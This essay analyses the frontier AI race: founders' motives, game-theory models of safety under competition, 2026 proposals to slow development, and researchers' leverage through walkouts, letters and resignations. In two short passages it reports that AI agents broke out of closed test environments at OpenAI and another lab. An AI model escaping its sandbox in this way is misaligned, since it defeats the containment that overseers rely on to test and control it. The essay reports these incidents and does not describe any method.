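Companies have committed trillions of dollars to AI while the heads of leading labs warn that people could lose control of it. Rivalry helps explain why the spending continues. In a race, each side expects a large advantage from being first, so each gains by hurrying even if all would rather go slowly.

### Why the founders started

Emails between OpenAI's founders are the most revealing record of a frontier lab's beginnings. They became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it much of its early money, sued it in 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the dispute as one over who should run OpenAI and prevent an AI "dictatorship".

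OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Tom's Hardware quotes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Musk that he did not think anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should do it first. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He worried that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

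This fear soon raised researchers' pay. When Altman heard that DeepMind meant to fight for OpenAI's first recruits, he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Altman believed the mission already motivated them, but he wanted to show that OpenAI would look after them. Musk agreed. By February 2016 the founding team had offers of $275,000 a year plus shares, and later recruits got $175,000 a year plus a bonus of $125,000 or the equivalent in shares.

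OpenAI's founders then concluded that they needed far more capital. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk backed plans for a for-profit business and accepted that OpenAI would not always share the science behind its advances. In late 2018, after leaving the board, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough to keep up with Google and that OpenAI needed billions a year.

The founders also feared one another. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* recounts that in 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told Musk they shared his worry about Hassabis, so they thought it was a bad idea to give Musk enough power to become a dictator himself. In the same email they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk called this "the final straw". The founders weren't writing for the public, so their emails are better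 evidence of motives than speeches are, but the two sides in a lawsuit chose which ones to release.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started another lab to build a technology they considered dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that many groups could build powerful AI, and that the size of the risk depends on how they do it. A careful company could publish safety methods for competitors to adopt, and put pressure on them through hiring. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

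Mark Zuckerberg's stated reason is closer to a business calculation. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was building too slowly and missing superintelligence. Suppose Meta would waste $200 billion by spending it if superintelligence comes late, and lose $1 trillion by not spending it if superintelligence comes early. Spending is then the better bet if the chance of an early arrival is above one in six. But every rival can do the same calculation, and if they all spend the money, none of them gains an advantage.

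Profit, glory, fear of a rival and belief in a mission all appear as motives in these accounts, and people with different motives would react differently if a competitor slowed down. Someone who wants profit will slow down if the expected return falls. Someone who wants the glory of being first may see a slower competitor as an opportunity, while someone who fears that competitor can slow down too. A founder whose mission is safe AI should be content for any careful lab to build it, but one who trusts only their own lab to be careful will race as hard as a founder who wants glory.

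### Why rivals can spend too much

Economists have studied this problem in patent races, in which the first company to make an invention gets the whole reward. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury showed that too many companies tend to enter such a race and together spend too much, because none considers the losses it causes the others.

Suppose the first lab to reach AGI gets a prize worth $100 billion on that date, and the others get nothing. Each lab pays $10 billion to enter and then has about a one-in-ten chance of success each year. If *V* is the prize, *h* is the rate of success (0.1 a year), *r* is the interest rate (also 0.1) and *n* is the number of labs, each lab's expected prize in today's money is

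*V* × *h*/(*r* + *nh*)

| Labs | Expected prize, all labs together | Total cost | Total gain | Gain per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 | $67 billion | $20 billion | $47 billion | $23 billion |
| 5 | $83 billion | $50 billion | $33 billion | $7 billion |
| 9 | $90 billion | $90 billion | nothing | nothing |

The total gain is largest with two labs, but others keep entering until there are nine and the gain has disappeared. The ninth lab expects to win $10 billion, which covers its cost. About $1 billion of that is new value, because its entry will probably bring success slightly sooner. The other $9 billion comes out of what the eight labs already in the race could expect to win.

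Overconfidence makes this worse. If every lab thinks it is twice as likely to succeed as it is, 18 will enter and spend a total of $180 billion on a prize worth $100 billion. Founders of frontier labs are probably more confident than most people, or they wouldn't have started one.

However, the public may gain much more from an invention than the winner earns. If AGI were worth $500 billion to society in this example, six labs would be the best number, so some of the apparent waste would be worthwhile. Real labs also earn money from products along the way. Loury's model leaves out the possibility that the winner's invention does great harm, which the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they fear.

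### A race that can end in disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that possibility as a contest in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

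A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest an *e* close to 1.

Since dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, *μ* measures how much capability counts compared with taking risks. A weak team can easily win by being reckless if *μ* is 0.1, but recklessness hardly helps if it is 10.

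Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs *ε*/*n* on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

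*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks because they have the most to make up. In the same two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so the average safety level is one-third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

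If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team can overtake only by accepting a safety level below *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stops trying when the leader's safety level is

*s* = Δ/*e*

When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

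| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger falls when capability matters more or enmity is lower, and it usually rises when more teams take part. But if teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

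More surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams don't know who is ahead or by how much. A trailing team then has no special reason to gamble, nor does a leader have one to hurry when a rival is close. Frontier labs know a lot about one another because outside testers score their models within days of release, although the labs keep their strongest models private. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build.

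The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of *e* and *μ*. The model also assumes a single winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Amodei's "Race to the Top" challenges the second assumption. If careful labs attract better researchers, precautions slow them down less. In the model, halving the speed that a lab loses through precautions has the same effect as doubling *μ*. In the two-team example with *e* = 1, this would cut the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, even when every team has full information. Published safety methods could have the same effect if they reduced how much precautions slow every lab.

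### What hiring does to the race

The effect of hiring on safety depends on which lab hires from the other. Suppose everyone knows that one lab has a capability of 0.8 and another has 0.5, with *e* = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader hires a group of researchers worth 0.1 from the weaker lab, its lead grows from 0.3 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If the weaker lab instead hires a group of the same value from the leader, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

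Meta's recruitment in 2025 looks like the second case, because Meta hired from OpenAI, which was ahead, and narrowed the gap for a while. Anthropic's hiring from DeepMind looks more like the first. Leads also tend to narrow when researchers move freely between labs, which could leave the leader less room for caution.

Secrecy makes the effect smaller. If each lab knows only its own capability, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.35 when it loses the group, instead of from 0.3 to 0.1. Either way, the model assumes that a leader uses its whole advantage for precautions. A real lab could use its lead to win customers or raise money instead, and a lab that keeps increasing its lead may also frighten its rivals more, which would raise *e*.

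### Is there a finish line?

In both models, whoever comes first gets everything, but AGI may not have a clear finish line, because companies define it differently and abilities arrive one at a time. Bauschard (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's warnings about China in *The Race to What?* He asks what it means to lead in AI (on which capabilities, by how much and for how long) and why a slightly better model would bring military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He still agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

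Being second has also hurt companies less than the models assume. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, well before Anthropic had a popular product, yet Anthropic had the leading model four years later. If a leader earns an extra $100 billion a year but competitors catch up in six months, being first is worth about $50 billion, which is a lot of money but doesn't justify risking a disaster.

This could change if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one lab is six months ahead when its models double the speed of its research. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old speed. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled. If research keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing, and a six-month lead could eventually give the leader a decisive advantage. Much of the disagreement about whether this is a race is therefore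 about how far recursive self-improvement can go.

Talk of a race can also help to create one. Suppose that two teams in the model, with *μ* = 1, know neither their own capability nor each other's. If they correctly believe that a rival's success would be half as bad as a disaster, they choose complete safety. If they wrongly believe it would be just as bad, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

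The industry's history fits this worry quite well. Fear of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI, and concerns about OpenAI helped produce Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Each new lab may be more careful than the one its founders feared, but it also adds a team to the race. Without these labs, Google might have had a long lead and moved slowly, as it did with LaMDA, or it might have gained the kind of power Musk feared.

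### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had called for government help with pacing.

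On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). It would also let the government block training or releases. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

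Anthropic on its own adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay.

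Suppose a lab builds a new model every 120 days and needs each model's help throughout the work on the next. A 14-day wait before using each new model would reduce the lab's pace to about 90% of its original level. A 60-day wait would reduce it to about 67%, and a 90-day wait to about 57%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. The difference between the short and long waits suggests that Anthropic is willing to give up much more speed if its rivals have to do the same.

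On the same day, Altman and Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. By OpenAI's account, an agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, and the company responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, both training and testing, "at a real competitive cost".

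OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and better models have lower scores. This simple measure could miss large gains in capability, because post-training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A lab might therefore stay within the limit and still build a far more capable agent.

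Constantin also notes that OpenAI doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The race model shows that those details matter because a team can gain by secretly breaking an agreement that would benefit both teams. If two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 don't know any capabilities and have no agreement, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and each has a 25% chance of winning without a disaster. If both promise complete safety and keep that promise, each has a 50% chance. But if one team secretly lowers its safety level to 0.82, its chance rises to about 54%, while the honest team's falls to 33%.

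This is the best argument for Amodei's view that the rules have to be law. But American law would not bind Chinese labs, so it could slow the race between American companies and still leave them worried about a foreign rival.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

Critics suspect that the leading labs want to protect their position. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large labs can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. If assessments and audits cost $50 million a year, they would equal just over 0.1% of Anthropic's current spending on compute, but 10% of a startup's $500 million budget.

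Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares at the time, and it raised $81 billion in its November listing, eleven days before Amodei's second essay.

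These objections apply to some parts of the plan more than others. Audits would cost small companies a larger share of their budgets, but lawmakers could exempt those companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Exemptions also carry a risk, because a small company can release a downloadable model that other people then strip of its safeguards. The proposed waits would probably hurt the leader most, since it would reach each new level of ability first and have to pause while others caught up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose them.

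Sacks prefers to hold companies liable for harm their products cause. In September he argued that labs worried about safety should slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harm, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's files. It works less well for a disaster too large for the company to pay for. A lab that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one.

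Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. Anthropic's 14-day wait is therefore voluntary, and the company could drop it if a rival got too close.

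## Can researchers use their scarcity to slow or redirect the race?

Amodei and Altman want laws or agreements between companies to slow the race. Their employees might be able to slow it themselves, by the following argument:

1. Frontier researchers are hard to replace.
2. Companies can't improve their models without them.
3. So researchers who act together can make a company accept conditions, such as a slower pace or no military work.

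The conclusion also requires that enough researchers want the same thing, and that the company believes they will leave if it refuses.

### How much would a walkout hurt?

A frontier lab can usually survive losing a few people, even famous ones. Google, for example, stayed close to OpenAI after losing all three technical leaders of Gemini. The production function that compares researchers with compute gives a rough idea of the effect of a larger walkout. The table assumes a compute weight of 0.7 and no replacement hires.

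| Share of researchers who leave | Research lost if the elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 19% | 17% |
| 95% | 85% | 59% | 41% |

The figures for large walkouts are probably too low. The formula treats all researchers as equal, but a lab might be unable to train a large model if the few dozen people who know how to keep a training run stable left together.

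AI agents may weaken this threat. Chandar and Frazier cite an OpenAI figure that agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. People still choose and direct that work, so for now a walkout would leave many agents with nothing useful to do. If OpenAI gets the automated researcher it wants by 2028, its staff will have much less leverage.

### Google and Project Maven

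In 2017 Google agreed to help the US military analyse drone video with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. The following spring more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanding that he cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

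The signatories were only about 5% of the workforce, but they got most of what they wanted. The concession cost Google little at the time. The contract was worth about $9 million, according to press reports, which was less than 0.01% of Google's yearly revenue, although some managers had hoped it would lead to much bigger contracts.

The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, so the employees' victory didn't stop the military from using AI to analyse drone video. It did change Google's own conduct for almost seven years, until the company dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

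The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that almost a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist the same pressure in early 2026. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon anyway, though it later tightened the wording on domestic surveillance.

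### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's staff won much faster in 2023. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had removed him kept a seat.

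The staff were in an unusually strong position because nearly all of them had signed, the board could grant their demand immediately, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable.

They also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of around $86 billion, roughly three times what OpenAI had been worth early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Microsoft promised to match their pay, but nobody could be sure this would cover the full value of their shares.

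The sale can't have been everyone's only reason for signing. If a quarter of the staff had joined too recently to sell anything, at least 80% of those recent hires must have signed for the total to reach 95%. They may have trusted Altman, resented the board for explaining so little, or felt pressure from colleagues. But even the newest recruits had unvested shares that would lose value if OpenAI collapsed, so financial interest and loyalty both favored signing for almost everyone.

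The outcome probably sped up the race, because the staff used their power to restore a chief executive who wanted to raise far more capital. The directors they defeated included Helen Toner, who had published research on AI safety.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint statement by frontier lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026. On the first day 1,134 people signed it, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* said that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace this work.

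The letter's signers neither asked any company to slow down nor threatened to leave. Their employers mostly agreed with them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI published a statement of support, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). The letter therefore shows what many researchers believe, but it didn't test whether they could force a company to act against its wishes.

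Its supporters were also a small minority. Even if all 1,171 people on a later version of the list were researchers or engineers, they would be less than 6% of the 20,900 that Zeki Data counted at ten companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and wanted to slow it, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

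People at competing labs signed the letter, which gave it one advantage over the earlier protests. If half of OpenAI's researchers walked out alone, many would probably go to Anthropic or Google, and the race would continue with a different leader. A joint demand by staff at all the leading labs would avoid this. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment saying he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

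A week after publication, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures and the support of a US congressman, who called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026)). By early December, Congress had not passed any law that did what the signatories asked.

### Pressure from inside, and public resignations

Researchers have had more success with smaller demands. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of sought-after researchers who openly challenge executives at OpenAI and other labs. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

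OpenAI says it bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources add that executives were responding to public hostility and to safety incidents, so the researchers' influence is not the whole explanation. But an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, which is what the argument from scarcity predicts.

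OpenAI has also shown that employees' leverage has limits. On 1 October it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company didn't present this as a punishment for dissent, but the firings may make other employees speak less freely.

Several people protested by resigning. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind left in September to do independent safety research. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned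 and wrote that labs should operate like nuclear plants.

Jacob Coxon attracted the most attention. After about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he announced on 8 September that he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would propose a law to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

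Four days later Amodei called for slower development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern that began with Coxon's post and grew when company heads joined in. The resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's call, but he had already signed the July letter, and models from both companies had broken out of their test environments that summer.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so the company can hardly have missed his labour much. He had influence because people believed that someone who had seen the newest models would be well informed. A single researcher may have more power by speaking publicly than by withdrawing their labour.

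### When does a company give in?

A company has a financial reason to give in to a demand when doing so would cost less than the walkout it expects. In the middle column of the walkout table, a lab that spends $20 billion a year on research compute loses about $300 million a year if 5% of its researchers leave, $3.8 billion if half do, and $12 billion if nearly all do. Even if managers see only a 10% chance that 5% will leave, the expected loss is about $30 million a year, more than Google's $9 million contract or Brockman's $25 million donation.

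A six-month pause in research is a much bigger demand. If it left half a year's research compute idle, it would cost the lab $10 billion, not counting customers lost to rivals. A pause would be the cheaper choice only if most of the lab's researchers credibly threatened to quit. Researchers have made such a threat once, at OpenAI in 2023, when their demand would also protect the value of their shares.

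The calculation leaves out publicity, which can make refusing more damaging, and the possibility that managers already agree with their staff. It also shows why researchers can redirect a company more easily than they can slow it down. Giving up one customer or changing its position on one bill does a lab little harm, while slowing down affects its whole business.

### How shares weaken the threat

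Researchers who threaten to leave also risk losing their unvested shares. That loss would be heavy at Anthropic, where most of the staff are recent hires. If 500 researchers with $10 million each in unvested shares resigned together, they would give up $5 billion.

Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his first shares would have vested, so he received none before Anthropic's listing in November. He said he now had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes his warning more credible, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years before leaving, so their shares had presumably vested. Anthropic asks applicants how they would feel if its shares became worthless, but few people have had to give up as much money as Coxon did.

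Shares can also make researchers want less change from their employer. If a protest led to a slowdown that cut Anthropic's value by 10%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million, even if nobody had to resign. Google's staff faced no such loss when they protested over Maven, and OpenAI's staff expected to gain from their protest in 2023.

Vested shares that an employee can't sell are a weaker restraint. According to *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026), Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued but can't sell. If his criticism reduced the company's value by 1%, he would lose $7,000. Someone with $100 million in shares would lose $1 million, but could more easily afford the loss.

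Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel all their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. It released former employees from the agreement, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

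Researchers who have sold enough shares to live on can criticise their employer or resign without worrying about their next salary. Staff at companies that pay very well may therefore be obedient until their shares vest, then become much more independent.

### Should a worried researcher join a lab?

People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Some argue that a lab will be safer if more of its researchers care about safety, and that employees can influence its decisions. Hubinger, for example, can work on alignment with Anthropic's newest models and also say publicly that the company has no adequate plan. Others reply that skilled people speed up the race whatever their intentions, and that a lab will replace anyone who leaves in protest.

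An article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (不懂经, 2026), summarises a New York Magazine feature on eight people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They knew about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies' leaders. Employees complained that managers listened carefully and promised change but did nothing. These accounts are evidence that employees' efforts to influence a company from within can fail, but not of how often they do, because people who felt they were making a difference had less reason to leave.

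The effect of someone taking a job is the difference between what that person does and what the next candidate would have done. Suppose a lab would reach AGI in five years if it left a job unfilled. A researcher who took the job would speed up the lab's work by 1% and, through better safety methods, lower the chance of a disaster by 0.03 percentage points. The next candidate would speed up the work by 0.8% and lower the chance by 0.01 points.

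| | AGI arrives sooner by | Chance of disaster falls by |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher takes the job | 18.1 days | 0.03 points |
| The next candidate takes it | 14.5 days | 0.01 points |
| Effect of the researcher's choice | 3.6 days | 0.02 points |

By joining, the researcher gives the world 3.6 fewer days to prepare. Joining does more harm than good only if losing a year of preparation would raise the chance of disaster by more than about two percentage points. If the lab would otherwise leave the job empty, the loss is the full 18.1 days, and the threshold falls to about 0.6 points. The numbers are invented, but they show that a researcher who is hard to replace needs a stronger reason to join.

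Resigning also has less effect when a researcher is easy to replace. Critics of joining therefore can't easily argue that hiring a researcher speeds up a lab a great deal but losing the same researcher barely slows it, although a departing employee may leave behind useful know-how.

A lab can also replace someone more easily than the whole field can. If OpenAI fills a vacancy by hiring from Google, Google then has a vacancy and may hire from Meta. When the number of qualified people is fixed, one job stays empty. A researcher who leaves frontier research altogether therefore slows the race by more than the example implies, at least until new people finish training, while one who moves to another frontier lab hardly slows it.

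Resigning can also weaken later protests. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried about safety, ten of them resign, and the lab replaces them with people who aren't worried. The next protest letter then has half as many likely supporters. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike left and the company dissolved the team they had jointly led, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI.

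People who leave the labs can still do useful work. Former employees have founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, and Benton and Engels chose independent research. Their main disadvantage is that the labs decide which models they can examine and when. If the law gave outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Amodei has proposed, a worried researcher would give up much less by staying outside the labs.
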